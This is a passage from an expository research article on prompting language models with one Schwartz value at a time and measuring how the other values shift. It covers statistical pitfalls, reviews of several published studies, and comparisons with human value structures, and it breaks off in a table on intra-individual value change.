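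Raw scores alone can also be misleading for an anchored model. Suppose the words "Answer as a person" make the toy model more agreeable, so that power rises to 6 and every other value to 5. Judged by raw scores, a power anchor appears to promote universalism. The centred shifts are +0.9 for power and −0.1 for every other value, so the anchor has no effect on the order of the other nine. It therefore makes sense to report both raw scores and centred shifts. When a value's raw and centred shifts have opposite signs, the change in the mean explains why.

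Some measures avoid the problem because the mean cancels out. Centring changes neither the difference between two values nor the correlation between one profile and a prediction. Rahman and colleagues' main measure is one of these, because it subtracts the average of the social values from the average of the personal ones. In the toy model, the neighbours' average score minus the universalism score is 0 in the anchor-only profile, 1 when only the neighbours rise, and 3.62 in the full circle.

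### Why the anchored value has to stay out of the comparison

Correlating the ten shifts with the cosine prediction gives a single score. The full-circle profile scores 1, as it should, but the anchor-only profile scores 0.47 even though it has no spillover.

All of that comes from the anchored value. Its shift is the highest and its predicted score is the highest, while the other nine shifts are identical and carry no information about the circle. For n evenly spaced values, the correlation in this case works out as

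√(2 / (n − 1)),

which is 0.47 for ten values and 0.33 for nineteen. Switching to a rank correlation doesn't help, since the anchor-only profile then gets 0.53.

| Profile | Correlation with power included | Correlation with power left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | 0.47 | Undefined |
| Anchor and neighbours | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Full circle | 1 | 1 |

With power left out, the anchor-only profile has nine equal shifts, so the correlation is undefined, as it should be for a model without spillover. The comparison should therefore exclude the anchored value, and its rise should be reported separately as a check that the model followed the instruction.

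The profile with raised neighbours still gets 0.75, because the neighbours did rise, as the circle predicts. The correlation can't show that the spillover stopped after one step, so a reader also needs the raw and centred shifts at each distance. The verdicts on the three profiles would then be no spillover, spillover to compatible values only, and spillover round the whole circle.

### The anchored score curve

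A real experiment has ten or nineteen anchors. Rozen and colleagues combine them into one anchored score curve, with the anchored value at position zero. A sine function fits this curve well for most of their models.

The average has a useful property. Let b(v) be the default score of value v, and let r(a, k) be the shift, under anchor a, of the value k steps clockwise from a. The score of that value is then

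b(a + k) + r(a, k),

where positions past the last value start again from the first. Averaging over all n anchors gives the curve at position k:

C(k) = (1/n) Σ b(a + k) + (1/n) Σ r(a, k).

As a runs through all the values, a + k also takes each value once, so the first sum is the average default score for every k. The default profile adds this same constant at every position, and only the shifts give the curve a shape. For example, a model that always rates benevolence 6 and power 1, whatever the instruction, produces a flat line. The curve therefore needs no separate default profile, although a single anchored profile does.

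The cancellation works only if every anchor counts equally. Suppose a model refuses to play a power-seeker and the researcher drops that anchor. If the model's default score for power is 1.5 points below its average, the remaining nine anchors put the curve 1.5/9, or about 0.17 points, too high at position zero. A model that ignored every anchor would then appear to respond slightly to the instruction. Unequal numbers of runs per anchor cause a smaller error of the same kind, so it is safer to average the runs within each anchor first.

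The bigger problem is that the average can fit the circle well even when some anchors fail. Suppose five of the ten anchors produce the full circular profile and the other five have no effect. The averaged curve then has half the height but exactly the right shape, and its correlation with the cosine is 1.

A cruder model can do nearly as well. Imagine one that knows only the difference between self-regarding and other-regarding people. Whichever value the prompt names, it gives 5 to the five values on that value's half of the circle and 3 to the other five. No single profile declines gradually. But a neighbour of the anchor shares its half for eight anchors out of ten, a value two steps away for six, and so on, so the averaged curve is

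5, 4.6, 4.2, 3.8, 3.4, 3

at distances 0 to 5. This steady decline has a correlation of 0.99 with the cosine, even with the anchor left out.

The separate profiles fit the circle much less closely than the average curve does, with a mean correlation of 0.52 across the ten. The correlation is 0.91 for hedonism and tradition, which sit in the middle of their halves, but only 0.15 for the four values at the ends of the halves (self-direction, power, security and universalism), because each of these has one neighbour in the other half. A smooth curve on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the order of all ten values. A researcher should also calculate the correlation for each anchor, and ideally draw the individual profiles faintly behind the average.

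### When the scale runs out

The algebra assumes that an anchor can shift a value by the same amount wherever the value starts, which isn't possible on a scale from 1 to 6. Human answers already lean towards the top. In the European Social Survey figures that GESIS reports, the average rating was 4.97 for an item about treating everyone equally and 3.10 for one about being rich. The first could rise by about one point and the second by almost three.

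Suppose the toy model's default scores are 5.5 for universalism and benevolence, 2.5 for power and 4 for the rest, and that a universalism anchor pushes every value by the full circular amount. These are the results for four of the values:

| Value | Default score | Intended shift | Score after clipping | Visible shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 5.5 | +2 | 6 | +0.5 |
| Benevolence | 5.5 | +1.62 | 6 | +0.5 |
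| Self-direction | 4 | +1.62 | 5.62 | +1.62 |
| Power | 2.5 | −2 | 1 | −1.5 |

Self-direction now appears to respond three times as strongly as the value in the instruction, and the two neighbours of universalism appear to respond very differently although the push on them was identical. Centring makes this harder to interpret, because the clipped scores lower the mean by 0.21. This raises every centred shift by the same amount, and self-direction's becomes +1.83.

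If a model strongly favours caring for others by default, universalism and benevolence anchors will therefore look weaker than power anchors, even if the model follows all of them equally well. Averaging doesn't remove this problem, because the default scores still cancel but the shifts now depend on them.

Ceiling and floor effects cannot be fully removed, but two precautions are sensible. One is to count how many ratings are at 1 or 6 for each anchor, and to repeat the analysis without the values that had less than a point of room to move. The other is to check how the same value responds to an anchor on the opposite side of the circle. If universalism has a default of 5.5, it can rise by only half a point, but it can fall by 4.5 points under a power anchor.

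### Uneven spacing

The cosine prediction also assumes that the values are evenly spaced, which human data don't support very well. With even spacing, all neighbouring values should be about equally correlated. In the German data that GESIS analysed, from nearly 3,000 people, achievement and power correlated at 0.98, but power and security at only 0.26. Power correlated more strongly with stimulation (0.51), three steps away, than with its neighbour security.

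Power's correlations with the other nine values correlate with the cosine at 0.61. This benchmark is rough because it comes from one country, uses two or three items per value and uncentred scores, and describes differences between people rather than a single anchored profile. Still, it suggests that a model that imitated Germans perfectly might score well below 1 when anchored on power.

A less strict test uses only the order of the values and checks whether scores decline in both directions from the highest point, as Schwartz expects. For a power anchor, scores should fall from achievement through hedonism, stimulation and self-direction to universalism, and from security through conformity, tradition and benevolence to universalism. The steps can be any size, and the two sides don't have to match.

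*Steering Geometry*, which looks for the circle in models' internal activations, uses the same cosine prediction with twenty values 18 degrees apart and reports a rank correlation alongside the ordinary one. The rank correlation doesn't assume that scores follow a cosine, but values at the same distance on either side still have the same predicted rank, so a lopsided profile scores lower.

### A shuffled order as a control

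A correlation of, say, 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing the correlation for a circle with the values in the wrong order. The simplest way to find out is to shuffle the values and repeat the calculation.

Yeste and Rosso used this control with their value-detection software. They trained it with a penalty based on the value circle, then with the same penalty but the values in a random order. The gains were small and no larger for the real circle than for the random one, so the improvement can't be attributed to Schwartz's theory. They also tested a step after training that uses the circle to choose a sentence's labels together. This made the labels fit the circle better, while a random order did not.

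For value anchoring, the researcher draws a random circular order of the ten values, recalculates all the distances, and computes the correlation for each anchor with the anchored value left out. All ten anchors should use the same shuffled order. The researcher then averages the ten correlations, repeats the process about a thousand times, and counts how many shuffled orders fit the profiles as well as Schwartz's order does. If many do, the profiles provide no evidence for his order in particular.

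The crude two-halves model passes this control even though it only distinguishes self from others. Ten values can form 181,440 different circles, ignoring the starting point and the direction. In 7,200 of them, about 4%, the five self-regarding values still sit together. Each of these circles gets exactly the same result as the real order, and no circle gets a better one. A researcher using the common 5% threshold would therefore wrongly conclude that the model follows Schwartz's circle.

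A second round of shuffling solves this by keeping the two halves intact and rearranging only the values inside each. The two-halves model gets the same result with all of these orders, including the real one. A model that has learned the finer structure, for example that hedonism is closer to stimulation than to power, should do better with the real order than with nearly all of the others.

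## How the other values move when one is anchored

Four published studies prompt a language model with one Schwartz value at a time and then measure all the others. Rozen and colleagues ran one, and Yehudai and colleagues ran another. Han, Choi and colleagues (*Value Portrait*, 2025) steered GPT-4o towards each of the ten values. Hyland, Newsham and Prince (*Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*) told GPT-4o-mini either to value or not to value each of the ten. The studies differ a lot in how much they report about the values the prompt did not mention.

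| Study | Models | Questionnaire | Results for the other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozen and colleagues | Six | PVQ-RR | One curve per model, averaged over nineteen anchors |
| Han, Choi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ratings of replies to real questions | Every shift for every anchor |
| Hyland and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | PVQ-RR | Plots and correlations |
| Yehudai and colleagues | Seven | PVQ-40 | Correlations pooled over ten anchors |

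The newest models in these studies date from the summer of 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. In a fifth study with a similar design, *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of changing how eight models rank values. Their results cannot test the circle because their values include privacy and respect, which are not among Schwartz's ten.

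### The averaged curve

Rozen and colleagues anchored GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2 on each of the nineteen values. In five of the six models, the anchored score curve looks like a sine wave. The anchored value scores highest, its neighbors score nearly as high, and the values about halfway round the circle score lowest. Gemma 2 9B doesn't follow this pattern, and Rozen and colleagues don't explain why. They draw a sine wave over the curves but give no number for how well it fits.

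They computed the curve to explain why anchored models produce a human-looking value map. If every anchor shifts the other values by an amount that depends only on their distance from it, then the correlation between two values across anchors depends only on how far apart they are. If the curve is an exact cosine, the correlations follow the same cosine, and values one step apart on a ten-value circle correlate at 0.81.

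A circular map doesn't require a cosine, however. In the toy profile where only the anchored value and its neighbours rise, the correlations are 0.55 for values one step apart, −0.14 at two steps, and −0.36 at three or more, which is enough to put the values in the right order on a map. If only the anchored value rises, every pair correlates at −0.11 and the map has no order. Gemma 2 9B, whose value map was among the closest to the human one, may therefore have spillover of a different shape rather than none.

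The curves also reduce 114 profiles, one for each model and anchor, to six averages. The toy models showed that such averages can look smooth even when some anchors fail. Only the GPT-4o study gives separate results for every anchor.

### GPT-4o, one value at a time

Han, Choi and colleagues measured the model with replies to real questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice column or a Reddit forum, rather than with Schwartz's questionnaire. One question asks for a lovely message to newly married friends. They recruited 681 people, who rated how similar such replies were to their own thoughts and also filled in a 21-item version of the PVQ. A reply counts towards a value if people's ratings of it correlate with their score for that value at 0.3 or more. GPT-4o then rated the replies on the same six-point scale the participants had used.

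This makes it unlikely that a high score comes from matching words in the instruction to words in an item. But one reply can count towards several values, so neighbouring values may share items, which would make them more likely to move together.

The steering prompt stated which value GPT-4o held and defined it in one sentence. The table gives the resulting shifts from unsteered GPT-4o, with the values rearranged into circular order. Each row is an anchor, and bold marks the anchored value.

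| Anchor | Self-dir. | Stim. | Hed. | Ach. | Power | Sec. | Conf. | Trad. | Ben. | Univ. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | **0.48** | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.39 | −0.29 | −0.17 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| Stimulation | 0.24 | **0.33** | 0.67 | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.23 | −0.29 | 0.14 | −0.25 | −0.82 |
| Hedonism | 0.07 | 0.24 | **0.77** | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.46 | −0.29 | −0.89 | −0.83 |
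| Achievement | 0.63 | 0.10 | −0.28 | **0.19** | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| Power | −0.28 | −0.19 | −0.18 | 0.49 | **0.55** | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.35 | −0.86 | −1.10 |
| Security | 0.84 | −0.67 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.07 | **0.56** | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Conformity | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.45 | **0.38** | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Tradition | −0.12 | −0.49 | −0.39 | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.57 | 0.75 | **0.70** | −0.75 | 0.16 |
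| Benevolence | 0.44 | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.27 | 1.08 | 0.41 | 0.21 | **0.11** | 0.24 |
| Universalism | 0.48 | −0.13 | 0.15 | −0.22 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −0.03 | 0.33 | 0.05 | **0.66** |

The power row is close to what the circle predicts. Achievement and security rise almost as much as power, and universalism, the opposite value, falls by 1.10, the largest fall in the table.

Han, Choi and colleagues conclude that the results match Schwartz's theory, based on eleven pairs of values, such as power and universalism or hedonism and stimulation. All eleven move as the theory predicts, whichever of the two values is the anchor. But ten values form 45 pairs, and some of the other 34 clearly don't move as predicted. A tradition anchor lowers benevolence, its neighbour, by 0.75. A security anchor raises self-direction, its opposite, by 0.84, which is more than it raises security. Only four of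 the ten anchors raise their own value the most.

Averaging the whole table by circular distance gives a fairer test than picking pairs. The last column shows a cosine with the same peak.

| Distance from the anchor | Average shift | Cosine with the same peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| 1 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| 2 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.23 | −0.38 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.47 |

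The shifts decline steadily with distance from the anchored value as far as the fourth step, then level off, and they are smaller than the cosine predicts. Their signs are mostly right, with 17 of the 20 shifts in neighbouring values positive and 24 of the 30 shifts at four or five steps negative.

The individual rows fit the cosine much less well than their average does. With the anchored value left out, the correlation between a row and the cosine is 0.91 for power and 0.76 for hedonism. For the other eight anchors it is at most 0.42, and it is close to zero for self-direction (0.10) and security (0.03). The mean over the ten anchors is 0.40, lower than the 0.52 of the toy model that only distinguished self-regarding from other-regarding values. These results come from one model and one wording per value, but they show that an averaged curve can fit reasonably well even when most of the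 individual profiles do not.

### What any persona does to GPT-4o

Security rises in eight of the ten rows and benevolence in only two, so part of the disorder seems to come from movement that has little to do with which value is anchored.

Han, Choi and colleagues found further support for this when they gave GPT-4o 25 demographic profiles, such as being male, being 20 to 39 years old or having a master's degree, in the same format as the value prompts. Security rose under all 25 profiles, by an average of 0.33, and benevolence fell under all 25, by an average of 0.45. Universalism fell under 24. Evidently, almost any human profile shifts GPT-4o's answers away from its defaults in a similar way.

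Han, Choi and colleagues infer that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence because anchoring the value raised it by only 0.11. But a typical persona with no stated values lowers benevolence by 0.45, so the anchor raised it by about 0.56 relative to that persona, a normal-sized effect for this table. The 1.08 rise in security under the same anchor is still odd, at about 0.75 more than under a typical persona.

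These general tendencies cancel out in the averages by distance, as default scores do in the anchored score curve, but they distort the individual rows. Subtracting each value's average shift over the ten anchors raises the correlation between the 90 shifts in unanchored values and the cosine from 0.40 to 0.48. The persona effect accounts for some of the mismatch but far from all of it.

### Anchoring a value and its opposite

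Hyland and colleagues tested spillover differently. They created ten personas who each value one thing, ten who each "do not value" one of those things, and a neutral persona, and ran each 300 times. If the model follows the circle, a persona who rejects one value should resemble one who embraces the opposite value.

They compared the profiles with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which labelled groups differ most and plots the groups along them. The personas who value conformity, security and tradition appeared close to those who reject self-direction and stimulation. The persona who values power appeared with those who reject benevolence and universalism. At the top of the plot, the personas who value hedonism and stimulation appeared with the one who rejects conformity.

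These groupings are good evidence of spillover. One prompt describes a person who values power, and another describes a person who does not value benevolence. Neither prompt mentions the other's value, so the two profiles would be unlikely to end up near each other if the model had changed only the value in the prompt. But the groupings match only Schwartz's four higher-order groups, and a model could produce them without capturing the order of the values inside each group.

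The wording of the prompts makes the result more surprising. Hyland and colleagues took some of the descriptive words from WordNet, a database of related words, and chose them partly by automatic similarity scores. Their hedonist is "characterised by moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity", and their person who does not value power is characterised by "weakness, knowledge, fairy". The hedonism persona still scored far higher on hedonism than the neutral one, so most of the effect probably came from the name of the value. One persona failed, with GPT-4o-mini giving nearly every item one of the two lowest ratings when it played someone who does not value achievement and is "incapable, stupid".

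Pooled over all 21 personas, the correlations also fit the theory at a coarse level. For example, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism correlate positively with each other, and power correlates negatively with humility. But Hyland and colleagues ran significance tests only on the values that the prompts targeted. They report the shifts in the other values only in plots, so their study can't show whether those shifts decline step by step.

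### The default profile under the anchor

An anchored profile is the default profile plus a shift, and the shift often isn't large enough to hide the default. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had default scores of −0.30 for power and 0.14 for security. Adding the shifts from the power row gives 0.25 for power and 0.61 for security, so security still scores higher than power under a power anchor. Han, Choi and colleagues don't specify which version they steered, but the result is the same with the defaults of every version they list.

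Rozen and colleagues report each value's average over all the anchors. Anchoring on power raises the power score and anchoring on universalism lowers it, but these effects roughly cancel over the whole circle. The averages therefore approximate the model's default, the profile it gives to a person in general. The table shows centred scores at temperature 0.

| Value | People | GPT-4 | Range over the six models |
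|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence-caring | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.74 to 1.57 |
| Universalism-tolerance | 0.37 | 1.26 | 0.90 to 1.93 |
| Universalism-nature | −0.10 | 0.98 | 0.01 to 1.17 |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | −0.31 | −0.61 to 0.04 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | −0.98 | −1.57 to −0.68 |
| Power-resources | −1.33 | −1.91 | −2.19 to −0.89 |
| Power-dominance | −1.40 | −2.14 | −2.30 to −1.72 |

The models' ratings mostly match people's on which values matter, but they are more extreme. All six models rate tolerance higher and dominance lower than people do. In GPT-4's profile, benevolence-caring is 3.3 points above power-dominance, compared with 2.2 points for people.

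The anchored models rank the values in much the same order as people do, with a rank correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. For comparison, when Rozen and colleagues checked their human benchmark against the European Social Survey, the rank correlation between the two groups of people was 0.79. However, the models' agreement with people is only weak evidence about anchoring. The effects of the anchors largely cancel in the average, so the agreement mainly shows that the models' answers reflect what people in general find important.

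Without any persona, GPT-4 ranked conformity to rules first and benevolence-caring 18th out of 19, whereas people ranked them 16th and first. Averaged over anchors, conformity to rules fell to 12th and benevolence-caring rose to second by score. Giving GPT-4 only a name to answer as, such as "Mr. Huang", moved benevolence-caring into a six-way tie for first at 0.66, probably because GPT-4 gave all six values the top rating. So most of the change in benevolence-caring came from answering as a person, not from the anchor.

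The same is true of GPT-4o, although a persona lowers benevolence in that model. The baseline for both models therefore needs to be the "Answer as a person" control.

GPT-4's preference for rules is unusual. Han, Choi and colleagues tested 44 models without steering them and found that most scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with human survey data on ten value dimensions and found that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealized core of values. It attributes this convergence to alignment training, which is meant to make models stable and controllable.

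Even a single model's default scores change with the questionnaire's format. Hyland and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the PVQ-RR without a value persona. On what appears to be a scale from 0 to 5, its average for societal security was 1.71 with each item presented alone, 2.79 with all items in one prompt, and 4.28 with the items presented one after another in a conversation. The 2.57-point gap between the lowest and highest averages is larger than any shift in the GPT-4o table, so anchored runs are comparable with the default only if both use the same format.

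### Which anchors are hardest to induce

A value can be hard to anchor if its default is very low, because the anchor has to raise it a long way before it overtakes the others, or if its default is very high, because it has little room left to rise.

In GPT-4's averages, power-dominance is 2.2 points below its neighbour, achievement. On a circle of nineteen evenly spaced values, anchoring dominance should raise achievement about 95% as much as dominance itself. Dominance would then barely close the gap and could not overtake achievement, however strong the anchor. It can rank first only if it rises by more than the circle predicts. The anchored value does rank first in the averaged curve, but the values' default differences cancel out there, so the curve doesn't show whether dominance ranks first under its own anchor.

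The second problem appears in Hyland and colleagues' comparisons with the neutral persona. They report t-statistics. With 300 runs in each group, dividing t by about 12.2 gives the difference in standard deviations. The table gives these differences for two values that GPT-4o-mini rates near the top by default and two that it rates near the bottom.

| Value | Default score (0 to 5) | Shift when the persona values it | Shift when the persona does not |
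|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism-tolerance | 4.95 | +1.6 | −7.4 |
| Benevolence-dependability | 4.88 | +2.9 | −8.4 |
| Power-dominance | 1.06 | +9.3 | −3.4 |
| Power-resources | 0.91 | +10.0 | −2.7 |

The numbers are large because a model's answers vary little between runs, so comparing the two directions within a row is more useful than interpreting the sizes. Each value moves much further in the direction where it has room. GPT-4o-mini's power scores rose well above the median person's, even though safety training might have made it hard for the model to play a power-seeker.

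Room on the scale doesn't fully explain how much a value rises under its own anchor. In GPT-4o, achievement rose by only 0.19, the second-smallest rise after benevolence, although its default score is low. In GPT-4o-mini it rose by about 7 standard deviations, so the weak result may be due to the items or the definition used for GPT-4o.

Security is the other awkward case. GPT-4o raised its security scores under almost any prompt. GPT-4o-mini raised them when told to value security, but its score for societal security stayed below the human median. The persona who does not value security scored above the median person on personal security, although its score was far below the neutral persona's. Both comparisons with people use centred scores. That persona's other descriptive words were "dirty, danger, area". If those words lowered most of its ratings, centring could make a low score for personal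 security look high.

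## Comparing anchored models with people

The anchored score curve compares a model with Schwartz's theory. To compare the model with people, a researcher can pool a few hundred anchored runs, treat each one as a separate respondent, and check whether the values correlate across these respondents as they do across a human population. Rozen and colleagues and Yehudai and colleagues both use this comparison to argue that anchored models have a human-like value structure.

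### From answer sheets to a single number

The comparison has four steps.

1. Put the scores in a table with one row per run and one column per value, and correlate every pair of columns. Ten values give 45 correlations and nineteen give 171.
2. Turn each correlation r into a distance, for example √(2 − 2r). Two values that correlate perfectly are then 0 apart, and two perfect opposites are 2 apart.
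3. Use multidimensional scaling to find positions on a flat page whose distances match these as closely as possible. The result is the value map.
4. Fit the model's map to the human one by Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates, mirrors and resizes one map until it lies as close as possible to the other. Then add up the squared distances that remain between the two positions of each value.

The fourth step is necessary because a value map has no natural orientation or size. One program may put power at the top and another at the bottom, without any disagreement about which values are neighbours. If both maps have their centre at the origin, and their squared positions add up to 1, the remaining sum is

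disparity = 1 − s²,

where s measures how well the two sets of positions line up after the best rotation. It works like a correlation between the maps. Disparity is 0 for maps of identical shape and can't exceed 1.

A disparity such as 0.15 is hard to interpret without reference points. The table gives the disparities for some simple hypothetical maps, assuming that the human map is a perfect circle with evenly spaced values.

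| The model's map | Disparity, ten values | Disparity, nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect circle, except that two neighbours have swapped places | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| A circle in which every value has swapped places with a neighbour (one stays put if there are nineteen) | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Four clusters, one for each higher-order group | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Two clusters, self-regarding and other-regarding | 0.58 | 0.59 |
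| Random positions | 0.83 on average | 0.92 on average |

With nineteen values, a map can misplace almost every value by one step and still have a disparity of 0.10. Disparity therefore reflects the map's broad layout much more than the exact order of the values. A model that reproduced only the four higher-order groups, and which of them oppose each other, would score about 0.2. These figures are approximate because a real human map isn't a perfect circle, but they show that a disparity has to be well below 0.2 to suggest that a model reproduces any of the order within the groups.

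### Why the map mostly repeats the curve

The anchored score curve explains why Rozen and colleagues' maps look human. A good curve and a good map are therefore largely the same finding, and a short proof shows why.

Suppose that there are n evenly spaced values, θ = 360°/n apart, and that the researcher anchors the model on each of them equally often. Under anchor a, let the score of value v be

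b(v) + h × cos(θ(v − a)),

where b(v) is the default score and h is the size of the anchor's effect. Over all the anchors the cosines add up to zero, so the average score of v is b(v). The covariance of two values v and w is the average product of their deviations from these averages:

(h²/n) Σ cos(θ(v − a)) cos(θ(w − a)) = (h²/2) × [cos(θ(v − w)) + (1/n) Σ cos(θ(v + w − 2a))].

Both sums run over all the anchors. The last one is zero, because its angles are also evenly spread round the circle. The covariance is therefore (h²/2) cos(θ(v − w)), and setting w equal to v gives a variance of h²/2. Dividing one by the other gives

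correlation of v and w = cos(θ(v − w)).

So the correlation r between two values is the cosine of the angle between them, and √(2 − 2r) is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. The value map therefore has to be a perfect circle.

The opposite case is just as simple. Suppose that only the anchored value rises, by h, and nothing else moves. Each value then scores h above its default under one anchor and stays at its default under the other n − 1. Its variance is h²(n − 1)/n². Two different values never rise together, so their covariance is −h²/n², and every pair correlates at

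−1/(n − 1),

which is −1/9 for ten values and −1/18 for nineteen. Every value is then equally far from every other. Ten points can't be equally far apart on a flat page, so the scaling program has to spread them out somehow. The picture may look round, but the order of the values on it is an accident.

The first result doesn't depend on the default scores b(v) or the effect size h. A model can therefore have a perfect value map even if its default profile is nothing like a person's. Because the map doesn't reflect the strength of the spillover, it can also be perfect when each anchor moves the model's scores by only a tenth of a point, as long as chance variation between runs doesn't hide the effect.

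The proof requires evenly spread anchors. Rozen and colleagues' list is not quite even because its twentieth phrase is about animal welfare. If that phrase acts as a second anchor for universalism-nature, it changes the correlations by at most 0.05, which is too little to matter.

The map can reveal a value that is consistently in the wrong place because it keeps every pair of values separate, while the curve averages over all the anchors. The GPT-4o shifts that Han, Choi and colleagues measured are a good test, since their average by distance looks orderly but most of the individual profiles do not. Treating the ten anchored profiles as ten respondents gives 45 correlations, one for each pair of values. Power and security, which are neighbours, correlate at −0.27, while security and universalism, four steps apart, correlate at +0.65. A map would probably put security on the wrong side of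 the circle, an error that the averaged curve hides.

Even so, pooling makes GPT-4o look more consistent than it is. Its 45 pooled correlations follow the cosine with a correlation of 0.62, while the individual profiles average 0.40.

### Five kinds of prompt

Rozen and colleagues compared value anchoring with four other prompts. The first was the plain questionnaire. The second gave the model a title and a surname, with 60 names from each of five ethnic groups. The third gave an age from 18 to 75, a gender, an occupation and a hobby, all chosen at random. For the fourth, the model wrote a persona of two or three sentences and then answered as that persona. Gemini, for example, wrote about Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who is passionate about her career and loves time with friends and family.

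The human map came from Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. The table summarizes the disparities over six models and two temperatures.

| Prompt | Average disparity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questionnaire | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Demographic details | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Name | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Invented persona | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Anchoring does clearly better on average. The plain questionnaire does badly, and its worst disparity, 0.92, is what random positions would give. Rozen and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the anchored maps and the human one. These probably restate the disparities, since √(1 − disparity) is 0.88 for the highest anchored disparity and 0.95 for the lowest.

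There are exceptions. On GPT-4, invented personas tie with anchoring at temperature 0.7 (0.22 each) and nearly tie at temperature 0 (0.25 against 0.23). On Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0.7, demographic details beat anchoring by 0.15 to 0.17. That gap is no bigger than the differences between temperatures for anchored prompts, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. Still, the result shows that a prompt can produce a human-looking map without mentioning any value.

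The comparison is also uneven. The map depends on how answers vary from run to run, and value anchors make them vary in a circular pattern because the researcher has placed one anchor at every point on the circle. But the name Ms. Garcia gives very little information about whether a respondent prefers excitement to security, so a model that reacts sensibly to surnames should give similar answers for all of them, and the remaining variation may have no clear structure. A high disparity for names is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a coherent picture of human values.

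For the same reason, a low disparity is more impressive from personas than from anchors. Nobody chose the personas to cover the circle, and Emily's description even combines achievement with benevolence, which lie on opposite sides of it. If GPT-4's answers for 300 such characters produce as good a map as its anchored answers, GPT-4 must have connected ordinary biographical details to values in roughly the way people's answers do. The personas may be stereotypes, but even stereotypes must have the right relations between values to produce such a map.

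What Table 1 of a paper like this can't settle is whether anchoring gives the most human-like individual respondents.

A map of values describes a whole population of questionnaire responses, and the correlations in that population can match those found in people even if every individual response is more extreme than any real person's.

### Mixing anchored runs into a population

Real populations don't divide into ten equal groups, each devoted to one value, so Yehudai and colleagues tried five ways of mixing their runs before drawing the map. They took the share of people who put each value first from earlier survey research, which also found that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. Three of the five mixtures differ only in how they treat these people.

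| Mixture | How it works | Average similarity, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Each of the ten anchors supplies 10% of the runs | 79.4 |
| Human weights, rescaled | Leaves out people with no dominant value and scales the other shares up to 100% | 80.9 |
| Human weights, spread | Divides the 53% equally among the ten anchors | 81.8 |
| Human weights plus unanchored runs | Runs without any value prompt stand in for the 53% | 82.8 |
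| Model-specific weights | Gives more weight to anchors whose runs have more human-like correlations | 78.8 |

Similarity here is 100 × (1 − disparity), although the table in *Teaching Values to Machines* describes it as a correlation. The averages for equal weights and for the mixture with unanchored runs correspond to disparities of about 0.21 and 0.17. Four clusters of values with no order inside them would have a disparity of 0.18 from a perfect circle. Yehudai and colleagues' scores are therefore good evidence that anchored models reproduce the four higher-order groups, but weak evidence for any finer structure.

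The mixture with unanchored runs did best in six of the seven models, and Yehudai and colleagues conclude that a model without a value prompt is the best stand-in for a person without a dominant value. This conclusion may call for some caution. If the unanchored answers equal the average of the anchored ones, adding them to the population shrinks every variance and covariance by the same proportion, so the correlations don't change, however many unanchored runs there are.

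An improvement can therefore only come from two sources. The unanchored runs may vary among themselves as people do, which seems unlikely given how badly the plain questionnaire did in Rozen and colleagues' comparison. Or the unanchored profile may differ from the average anchored one, as it does in GPT-4o, where almost any persona raises security and lowers benevolence. The mixture then contains two kinds of respondent, an AI assistant and a set of role-played people, and the difference between them affects every correlation. That difference might bring the map closer to the human one, but it has little to do with people who have no dominant value.

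The failure of the model-specific weights is easier to explain. Yehudai and colleagues calculated them from the correlations among repeated runs of a single prompt. Those runs differ only by chance, so their correlations are a poor measure of how well the model understands the value in question.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

An anchor changes one respondent's answers, and its effects can be quite different from correlations across a population, which describe how people differ from one another. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have a lower resting heart rate than people who don't, but exercise raises a person's heart rate while it lasts.

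Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues apply this distinction to values in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, separating value traits, which guide a person over time and across situations, from value states, which guide a single act. They measured the value states of 374 people during 13,873 acts by asking them about their behaviour as it happened.

*Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) then compared four structures, covering variation in traits and in states, each between people and within one person. Three overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults filled in the PVQ-RR and reported for a week at a time how important each value was in their everyday actions. All four structures fitted Schwartz's circle to some degree but deviated from it in places. The paper argues that the variation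 of states within a person captures the theory's claim best, because the theory is about conflicts that a person experiences when acting.

An anchored run partly resembles two of these structures. If each run represents a different person, the population map is the right comparison. If the model is one respondent whose priorities the prompt has changed, people whose priorities change are a better comparison.

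#### Changes over months and years

In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues measured the values of four groups of people twice, subtracted each person's first scores from their second, and checked whether the changes formed a circle.

| Group | Time between measurements | Main departures from the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 811 school students in and around Germany | 9 months | Achievement and power swapped, and so did universalism and benevolence |
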